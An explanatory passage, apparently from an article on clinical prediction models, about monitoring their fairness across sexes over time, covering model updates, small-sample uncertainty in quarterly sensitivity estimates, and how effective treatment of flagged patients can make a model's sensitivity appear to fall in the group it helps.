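Davis and colleagues also ran a version of each model that they updated whenever its calibration across all patients deteriorated. The updates returned the specificity gap to near its original size for readmission and slowed its growth for death, but made no difference to it for pneumonia. Updating the pneumonia model improved its calibration more in men, who had 91% of the operations, so the calibration gap, which had narrowed, widened again. A rule against any update that widens a gap would have blocked this one, even though it helped men and left women no worse off than before.

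Quarterly monitoring also brings back the problem of small numbers. The study had about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, with at most 37 deaths within 30 days. At a sensitivity of 82%, the interval around one quarter's estimate extends about 12 points either way. Specificity is estimated from thousands of women, so its interval extends only about a point either way, which probably helps explain why the clearest trends were in specificity and accuracy. A hospital can pool several quarters to estimate sensitivity more precisely, but it will then take longer to notice a change.

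Successful treatment can also distort monitoring. Suppose a hospital starts using the model in the running example, and treating flagged patients prevents half of the events in women and none in men. Of the 80 events the model flagged in women, 40 still happen, along with the 20 it missed, so sensitivity in women appears to fall from 80% to 67%. In men it stays at 76%. The model would seem to work worse in women than before, although only women have benefited from it. To tell a failing model from a successful treatment, the hospital needs to know which flagged patients were treated. Hoche and colleagues recommend recording how clinicians respond to a model's advice and comparing those responses, and patients' outcomes, across groups.
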